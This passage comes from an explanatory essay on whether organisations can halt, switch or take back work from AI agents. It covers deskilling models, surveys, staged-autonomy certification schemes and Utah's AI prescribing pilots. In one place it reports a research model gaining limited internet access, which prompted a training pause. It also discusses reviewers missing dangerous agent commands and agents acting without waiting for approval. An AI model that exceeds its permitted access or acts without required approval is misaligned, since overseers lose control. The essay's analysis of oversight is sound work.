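The option-value view depends on people being able to act on bad news about agents. Suppose the car insurer discovers in 2028 that its agent has been underpaying injured passengers. It could stop the agent, replace it with another supplier's, or give the claims back to clerks. A company may find one of these easy and another practically impossible.

### Stopping an agent

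OpenAI stopped some of its systems twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

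OpenAI's 11-day pause in training and testing shows that a company under heavy competitive pressure can stop for safety reasons, at least briefly. But this was easier than stopping agents that customers rely on, because it delayed future models without requiring anyone to take over work from the paused ones.

The insurer can switch the agent off in seconds, but it can't leave it off for long unless it has enough people to do the work. Say it cut 700 of its 1,000 clerks when the agent took over, and each clerk settled ten claims a day. With the agent off, the remaining 300 can settle 3,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, provided they still work at their old speed. A stop as long as OpenAI's second pause would leave 77,000 claims unsettled.

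### Changing the supplier

Replacing one AI model with another may only require changing a setting, but some models are harder to remove. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about Chinese models that companies can download and run themselves. Their report found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, adopt these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. It warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

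The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so a long removal time helps their case for acting early. But removal might plausibly be slow. A company that has adapted a model to its own data has to repeat that work with the replacement. If it has built the model into products, its customers have to test the new version too, and some of them may not know which model they have been using. A developer can't withdraw a downloaded model or raise its price, so using one can make a company less dependent on its supplier, but it can also make it harder for a government to get the model removed.

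In the *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 66% of 204 leaders of large US companies agreed that their organisation could "future-proof" its AI strategy. KPMG's examples of this include avoiding lock-in to particular tools or vendors, but also adapting to regulation and scaling AI responsibly, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they think they could switch tools or vendors. In Euronews' *Companies are rushing into AI, but adoption is still lagging* (2026), a KPMG executive in France warns against relying on a single model.

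Coding agents may also make suppliers easier to leave. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves. But an insurer that replaces its agent with a better one, or builds its own, still depends on an agent. If it no longer trusts any agent with injury claims, it needs people who can settle them.

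### A model of skill and delegation

Whether those people still exist is the subject of Huang and Vishnoi's model. It follows one person who does many similar tasks, handling some alone and giving the rest to an AI. The person's skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work, and *p* is the share of tasks that go to the AI. Both change over time:

rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *d* × *p* × *s*]

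rate of change of *p* = *v* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

The square bracket in the equation for skill balances practice against decay. People learn from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. They get no practice from tasks they delegate, so their skill fades at a speed that depends on *d*. In the equation for delegation, *a* is the AI's skill, and the squares measure how far the person and the AI each fall short of perfect work. The person delegates more when the AI's work is closer to perfect than their own, and less when it is further away. The number *v* sets how quickly habits respond to results, and the factors outside the brackets keep *s* and *p* between 0 and 1.

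The process has two stable outcomes. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the person has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a tipping point, where skill equals the AI's skill and the share delegated is

*p* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + *d* × *a*).

With AI skill 0.5 and decay strength 2, this is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. With AI skill 0.8, it is 0.2/1.8, or 1/9. A curve through the tipping point divides the starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. To reach full skill, people who start out less skilled than the AI can delegate no more than the tipping point suggests, and possibly less.

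Take two clerks who both start with a skill of 0.4. One initially gives the AI 15% of her claims and the other gives it 30%. With *d* = 2 and *v* = 3, Huang and Vishnoi's default values, the equations give these results:

| | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | Skill 0.5, delegation 1/3 | Skill 0.8, delegation 1/9 |
| Clerk who starts at 15% | Full skill, no delegation | No skill, full delegation |
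| Clerk who starts at 30% | No skill, full delegation | No skill, full delegation |

A manager might not notice the difference in time. With the weaker AI, both clerks at first become more skilled and delegate more. The clerk who started at 30% reaches a skill of about 0.43 before she begins to decline. With the better AI, even the more cautious clerk loses her skill.

The path dependence arises because delegation depends on results. If a rule fixes *p* instead, skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + *d* × *p*), wherever it started. At a fixed 30%, both clerks would end up with a skill of 0.54. Neither would become an expert, but both could still do a fair share of the work if the agent stopped.

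Huang and Vishnoi prove that anybody who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse than if they had never used it. Their result depends on assuming that practice alone would in time make the person perfect, and so better than any AI in the model. That assumption is doubtful for many tasks in 2026. If the AI does better work than any amount of practice could produce, delegation needn't reduce the quality of the work, although it still leaves people less able to take over.

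Under the equations, a clerk with no skill who delegates everything produces work of the AI's quality. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the shortfall is (1 − 0.8)², or only 0.04. If the AI stops, the shortfall rises to 1, the largest possible. A better AI therefore leads more people to delegate everything and makes the consequences harder to see, because the work stays good until someone switches the AI off.

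Skill can return in this model if people go back to working alone, but recovery takes longer after a longer decline. A clerk who stops delegating when their skill has fallen to 0.05 needs more than twice as long to get back to 0.5 as one who stops at 0.25. People also lose less skill if they study the AI's work instead of just passing it on. Huang and Vishnoi add a term for this learning, with strength *b*. Skill in the low outcome is then *b* × *a*/(*b* + *d*), or about 0.27 for *b* = 1 and the better AI.

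This model describes one learner and doesn't measure any organisation. Huang and Vishnoi chose the equations partly because they could analyse them, and they present the results as qualitative. They found the same general pattern in versions with several skills, uneven AI performance and mistaken beliefs about the AI. For example, a clerk who overestimates the AI is more likely to end up without skill. Unlike the single learner, a company can hire a skilled clerk from elsewhere, or keep some people in practice while others delegate. It could also test the model by occasionally giving clerks claims to settle without AI and checking whether some clerks near the predicted boundary end up skilled while others end up without skill.

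### Skill after using AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The study included only colonoscopies the doctors performed without the AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

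Among 1,000 patients, that would mean about 60 fewer with a detected adenoma. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from under two percentage points to more than ten. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the result. If the AI did cause the fall, a hospital that switched it off would, at first, have doctors who detected fewer adenomas than they did before using it. The study didn't follow doctors long enough to show whether their detection rate would recover with practice.

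In a newer trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did assign people at random. The 52 programmers, mostly junior, completed tasks using a programming library they didn't know, either with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The group with the assistant finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been chance. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who only had it write the code. The trial covered a single short session and measured skills that people failed to acquire, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost skills they already had.

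How the AI helps seems to matter too. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. A supervised tool might therefore preserve skill if people have to reason through a case, but probably not if they only have to accept a finished answer.

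These studies cover doctors, programmers and schoolchildren over short periods. They support the part of Huang and Vishnoi's model in which people learn less, or lose skill, when an AI does the work. None tests whether people then delegate more because they are less skilled, the feedback that creates the model's tipping point.

Losses could also come from people who never enter a profession. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years. Press coverage links the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but the enrolment figures can't establish a cause.

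If the decline lasts, companies could have fewer people in the 2030s who can supervise coding agents or take over their work. The field was among the fastest growing until recently, so companies can still draw on many graduates, and some future supervisors may come from other subjects. But a shortage would be slow to fix even if companies raised salaries immediately, because new students need years of study and work before they can judge a difficult system.

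### Why one person may not go back alone

People also delegate because their colleagues do. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* examines what happens when many users each choose between relying on AI and checking its work. Choices that are sensible for each user may together lower everyone's standards.

In the paper's version of Arthur's model, whether a person goes back to manual work depends on how many colleagues do. Suppose that in an office of 101 people, delegating is now worth 1 to each person for its own results, plus 0.05 for each colleague who delegates, perhaps because everybody expects instant replies. Working by hand is worth 4. If all 100 colleagues delegate, delegating is worth 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, so nobody goes back alone. If at least 41 of them go back, delegating is worth less than 4 and the rest will want to follow.

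In this example, people only need to move together, as the railways of the American South did. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes a harder case, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating whatever the others do, although all would be better off with higher shared standards. If the forty-one people agreed to go back, each would then be tempted to start delegating again, so they would need a rule that somebody enforces. The paper therefore predicts that communication and institutional norms would help. It also describes these collective states as only locally stable, so a run of serious AI errors could make enough users lose trust for the whole group to change its habits.

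### Are companies pulling back?

Some surveys from 2026 suggest that companies became more cautious about autonomy. The clearest shift appears in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), from the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 75% said in July that their organisation let agents change live systems after automated tests but without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

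The July and August respondents were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the fall doesn't show that any particular company changed its position. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. More of them were final purchasing decision-makers than in July (53% against 44%), but that alone doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers.

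The comparison looks less reliable because use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the August sample probably contained a different kind of company. Machine Learning Times reports another wave of the survey, apparently an earlier one, in which two-thirds of companies allowed unreviewed changes or were working toward them. The July figure may simply have been unusually high.

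The fall also combines companies that took work back from agents with companies that only dropped plans to hand it over. In August, 32% of the organisations with agents already allowed some low-risk changes without review, while 24% were still building toward it. Companies have a reason to hesitate, since 61% of those that test AI before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year. But the share of respondents who expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment hardly changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August.

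In *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, Blake (2026) writes that the share of technology leaders in a KPMG survey whose companies bar autonomous AI decisions in certain high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. KPMG's own figures for all industries changed much less, from 43% in an earlier survey, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, to 49% in the third quarter of 2026. With about 200 respondents in each survey, a six-point difference could easily be chance.

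The technology sample is even smaller. The June technology edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 100 US leaders and doesn't include the 22% figure. If the October survey was the same size, the reported jump is from 22 people to 67. Sampling error alone would almost never produce a change that large, but a different question or different respondents might. Blake's number is therefore weak evidence for the size of the change, although KPMG's own results show that such bans are common.

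A company that bars agents from certain decisions may not be taking work back from them, since agents may never have made those decisions. In KPMG's third-quarter survey, the share of organisations building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%. Blake reports that deployment among the technology companies reached 100%. These companies seem to be setting limits on agents while using more of them.

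The broadest evidence that companies pull back from agents concerns cost. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories, and 49% had delayed or scaled back agent deployments when the costs began to outweigh the benefits. The report elsewhere describes these deployments as "rephased", and it doesn't separate companies that waited from companies that withdrew agents already in use. Still, competition can evidently keep work with people when agents cost too much. Cheaper models would remove that reason for keeping work with people, but a company that withdrew an agent over safety might not bring it back just because the price fell.

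Overall use of agents is still growing among large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Companies can evidently slow down or set limits, but there is much less evidence that they have returned established work from agents to people.

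### What it would cost the insurer

The insurer's choices after discovering the underpayments differ in cost and in how that cost changes over time. Suppose hiring and training a clerk costs $10,000 and employing one costs $50,000 a year. The table uses these figures and the earlier estimate for switching systems.

| | Stop the agent | Change supplier | Restore human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | 7,000 more unsettled claims each day | $320,000 to $500,000 for new connections, testing and retraining | $7 million to hire and train 700 clerks, then $35 million a year to employ them |
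| Time needed | Seconds | Weeks or months, possibly years if other products contain the model | Months, or years if few trained people are left |
| How the cost changes | Rises as the agent takes over more work | Falls as coding gets cheaper, though testing may stay expensive | Rises as people lose practice |

AI progress tends to make it easier to switch between agents and harder to move work from agents back to people. A company might feel free because it has several competing suppliers, while losing the ability to do the work without agents.

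Keeping some people in practice would preserve that ability, but the result depends on how the insurer divides the work. Suppose it reserves a tenth of its claims for people. If every clerk settles one claim in ten by hand and delegates the rest, Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation gives a skill of only about 0.05. If 100 clerks instead settle all 1,000 of those claims by hand each day, they keep full skill in the model and can train others in an emergency. Everyone else may lose the skill, so the insurer would need to protect this group from later cuts.

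Those clerks would cost $5 million a year, less whatever the agent would have charged for the same claims. Suppose a forced stop would cost the insurer $50 million without the clerks and $25 million with them. If we ignore the saving on the agent, the clerks are worth paying for only if the chance of a forced stop is above 20% a year. An insurer that thinks the chance is 5% would let them go, even if its customers would suffer most from the unpaid claims. Rules about when an agent must lose some of its autonomy would have to allow for this, because work can't go back to people if nobody is left who can do it.

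## Rules for raising autonomy by stages

A plan for staged autonomy needs rules for moving an agent up a stage and back down. Many plans describe the stages but leave these rules to whoever runs the agent. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages and proposes that each move depend on demonstrated reliability, but it leaves the approval thresholds to organisations. Other designs are more specific, and Utah has written such rules into contracts with companies whose AI prescribes medicine.

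### A certificate that caps autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, with each level defined by the role left to the user. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company could issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes.

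Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If the developer changes any of them in a way that could alter how the agent deals with its user, the certificate lapses until the developer repeats the procedure. Minor updates could get faster approval.

To find an agent's autonomy level, a tester first lets it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. This could misjudge a careless agent that does the work badly and never asks for help. It would fail alone, so it might get a low autonomy rating for needing help, even though it acts without waiting for any. The issuer would also have to check that the agent stops when it should. Feng and colleagues present these as early ideas and haven't tested them.

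### Promoting one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) proposes giving each of an agent's skills its own tier of autonomy. At first, the agent only watches a professional work. Next it writes drafts in a sandbox, and after that it writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them. In the last tier, it acts alone under monitoring. With separate tiers, the car insurer's agent could settle windshield claims alone while a clerk still approved its letters to injured passengers.

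Promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of the last *N* outputs that a person had to correct:

ρ = corrected outputs / *N*.

After the watching stage, a skill moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows of *N* outputs earlier.
- ρ is at or below a fixed limit.
- If the company has a reliable automatic quality score, a set share of the outputs reaches the required score.
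- A person records an explicit authorisation.

The software moves a skill down, without needing authorisation, when ρ rises above another limit or when the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To move back up, the skill must meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation.

The first condition would keep a perfect agent from ever moving up, because a skill that needed no corrections in either window can't improve on zero. If each window has 100 outputs, an agent whose error rate stays at 2% would pass by luck about 40% of the time. It would make more sense to limit how high the true error rate could plausibly be than to require improvement.

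A more serious problem is that a low ρ may mean the reviewer has stopped reading. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, an agent that got 10% of its outputs wrong would show a correction rate below 1.4%. To check for this, Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices. The company could then divide ρ by the share of planted errors the reviewer caught, which in this example would give the true error rate of 10%.

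At the top tier, people step in only for exceptions, so ρ could fall simply because people are reviewing less work. Demotion would then depend on the automatic checks, unless people kept reviewing a random sample.

Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, tested other parts of their system but not the promotion rule. One model answered 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1. Adding a description of the professional's methods raised the average grade from 0.717 to 0.957. The average fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to combining several drafts. They report no significance tests, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

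### Permission that depends on current evidence

A proposal from November 2026 replaces occasional promotions with permissions that software recalculates whenever something relevant changes. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), the rule has the form

permission = *F*(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy),

and the result can never exceed the ceiling, which a person sets. Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable to present conditions. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets. If markets become chaotic, the test report is still genuine, but it no longer shows that the agent can trade safely. The software could then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or allow it only to give advice. It could restore the permission later, if evidence supported that.

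This design can reduce autonomy before the agent makes a mistake, whereas a correction rate rises only afterwards. It also deals with actions already under way by giving each change in permission a new version number. If the software approved an order under version 41 and the order is still waiting when version 42 takes effect, a gateway rejects it.

Shajari tested a prototype in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored permissions as intended, and rejected outdated orders. The tests show that software can follow such rules, but not that the rules allow the right amount of autonomy. Someone also has to specify in advance which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody recorded that an agent's tests assumed calm markets, the agent would keep its full permissions in a market crash.

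### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. On October 5, 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI may prescribe only certain creams and other topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

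Utah's general rules for such pilots differ somewhat, according to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first stage, two independent physicians approve each prescription. To move up, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and must never miss a "hard stop", a condition that requires it to stop or refer the patient. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

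These case numbers limit what a clean record can prove. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The table shows how this applies to the acne pilot and to a pilot run by Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

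| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Point in a Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Acne: end of approval in advance |
| 250 | 1.2% | Legion: end of approval in advance |
| 500 | 0.6% | Acne: end of full review afterwards |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Legion: end of full review afterwards |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Beyond both |

If 10,000 people a year used the acne service, a serious error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors a year. The real rate may be far lower, and the narrow choice of treatments limits the harm. But the first 500 cases alone couldn't justify letting the same AI prescribe riskier drugs.

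Sampling also finds rare errors slowly. If reviewers check a random 10% of cases, an average of ten errors occur by the time they see one, however rare errors are. Complaints from patients might reveal a problem sooner.

The acne pilot is too new to have produced results, but figures are available for the first five months of a prescription renewal pilot with the company Doctronic. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the others. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 recommended renewals that physicians wouldn't yet approve and about 87 referrals they considered overly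 cautious.

Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's thresholds. But according to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 98% agreement might reflect easy cases or deferential reviewers as much as a better AI. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office now expects companies to publish both how often the AI disagrees with reviewers and how often reviewers disagree with each other.

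Utah's rules provide for moving back to an earlier stage. After a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. A gradual decline in agreement would appear in the monthly reports, but somebody would have to notice it and act. The state can also end a pilot at any time. A pilot lasts at most a year, though the state can extend it up to twice. When it ends, the ordinary rule applies again.

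In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state kept the pilot running and pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

But the state did tighten the rules. Originally, Doctronic could move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. A group of drugs with only ten cases could have moved up with the rest, although ten cases without errors are compatible with an error rate of 26%. Each group now needs 250 cases of its own. The state also removed two drugs from the list and started an independent evaluation. People did act on what they learned, but they made these changes before Doctronic's AI had any autonomy to take away.

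### Who decides on promotion

AI developers currently make many of the decisions about when their own agents move up a stage. They profit when the agents do, so they have a reason to prefer easy tests. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it aims to give the model more autonomy as trust grows, and it treats granting irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step. This commits the company to a direction but doesn't specify what evidence would establish trust. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Those reviews control who can use a model, not how long it may act without approval.

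In Utah, a company can propose its own benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. Outside checks of the reviews also matter, because the companies still employ the physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions. Feng and colleagues would use an outside issuer, but if developers could choose among competing private issuers, they might pick the most lenient.

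A company can also weaken a strict test by repeating it. Suppose promotion requires 100 cases without a serious error, and the agent's true rate of serious errors is 3%. The agent has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. If the company restarts the count after every failure, the agent has nearly an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The rule therefore has to limit attempts or count earlier failures.

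Who can change the rules also matters. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office's director amend the safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing agency. The acne pilot's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment, so if Nolla refuses a stricter test, the state's main alternative is to end the pilot.

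### Moving down needs people

An automatic demotion works only if somebody can take over the work. Suppose the acne service grows to 2,000 prescriptions a week and each review takes five minutes. Checking a tenth of them takes about 17 hours a week, less than half of one doctor's time. Having two doctors approve every prescription would take 333 hours a week, or more than eight full-time doctors. If the company can't find that many, it will have to suspend the service when a demotion occurs.

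That may be acceptable for acne, but patients who need heart medicine can't wait while a company recruits doctors. A company that expects a demotion to interrupt its service also has a reason to argue that an incident wasn't serious enough to justify one. A rule could reduce this temptation by capping the number of patients at what the available doctors could handle after a demotion. The service would then grow more slowly and save less on doctors.

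### New models and old records

An agent can also gain autonomy it hasn't earned if its model is replaced but it keeps the old model's record. Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns that suppliers may significantly change a medical AI after approval without the original level of scrutiny, TechTarget reports. Feng and colleagues' certificates address this by lapsing when the model changes. In Shajari's design, permission doesn't automatically carry over after a relevant change, and the software checks which evidence still applies.

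Restarting the trial with each new model could make promotion impossible. If a service sees 50 patients a week, a 500-case trial takes ten weeks, so an agent that gets a new model every two months would never finish. The company could keep the old model longer, but patients would then miss improvements, including safer behaviour.

A compromise would be to run the new model on stored cases and have physicians examine every decision that differs from the old model's. This is much faster, though it wouldn't reveal mistakes that both models make or show how patients respond to the new model's questions. The company could then add a short period of full review, and repeat the whole trial only if the differences were large or the new model had wider permissions.

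### Companies outside the scheme

Utah's scheme gives companies a reason to join, because a company that stays outside still has to follow the ordinary prescribing rules. A voluntary scheme for refunds or coding would give companies a reason to stay out, because members would be in the same position as the refund firm that kept its clerk.

Certificates might spread without a law if enough buyers demanded them. Feng and colleagues want agents to be able to read each other's certificates. A garage's agent could then refuse to negotiate with an insurer's uncertified agent. Each business that adopted this policy would make a certificate more valuable to the next developer, which is a case of increasing returns. But the same process could entrench a poor certificate if the first popular issuer had weak tests.

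Even a legal requirement covers only one jurisdiction. A company that finds Utah's conditions too strict could look for a more lenient state. But starting in one state lets the others look at its results before they decide.

### What real choice costs

The car insurer could use these ideas before letting its agent settle windshield claims alone. A clerk who costs $50,000 a year and settles ten claims a day costs about $20 per claim. If checking the agent's draft takes a quarter as long as settling a claim, each check costs about $5, and 3,000 checks cost $15,000. The table shows what each safeguard might cost the insurer.

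| Safeguard | Choice it protects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body sets the test and limits repeats | Refusing a promotion that would be profitable | $15,000 for 3,000 checks, plus the outsider's fees |
| Planted errors | Finding out whether approvers still read | About $100 for 20 planted errors |
| New trial after a major model change | Rejecting a worse model | Up to $15,000 each time, and a delay |
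| Permission that expires | Ending autonomy without first having to prove harm | Less certainty for anyone investing in the agent |
| Legal requirement for every insurer | Waiting without losing customers to faster rivals | Slower and dearer service for customers if the agent is in fact safe |
| Clerks who keep settling claims by hand | Returning the work to people | $5 million a year for 100 clerks |

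Most of these rules are easy for a large insurer to follow. One with 300 windshield claims a day could finish 3,000 checks in two weeks, while a small insurer with three a day would need about four years. Strict tests could therefore help large companies get further ahead, unless smaller ones can pool their cases or rely on a shared trial of the same agent.

The clerks are by far the most expensive item, and several other safeguards depend on them. If a permission expires when nobody can do the work by hand, the insurer has to renew it or leave claims unpaid, and a regulator would be under pressure to agree. The insurer may not keep the clerks voluntarily, so a rule that lets agents move down a stage would also have to require companies to keep enough trained people. Companies would have to show that these people can do the work, for instance by switching the agent off for a day each year.
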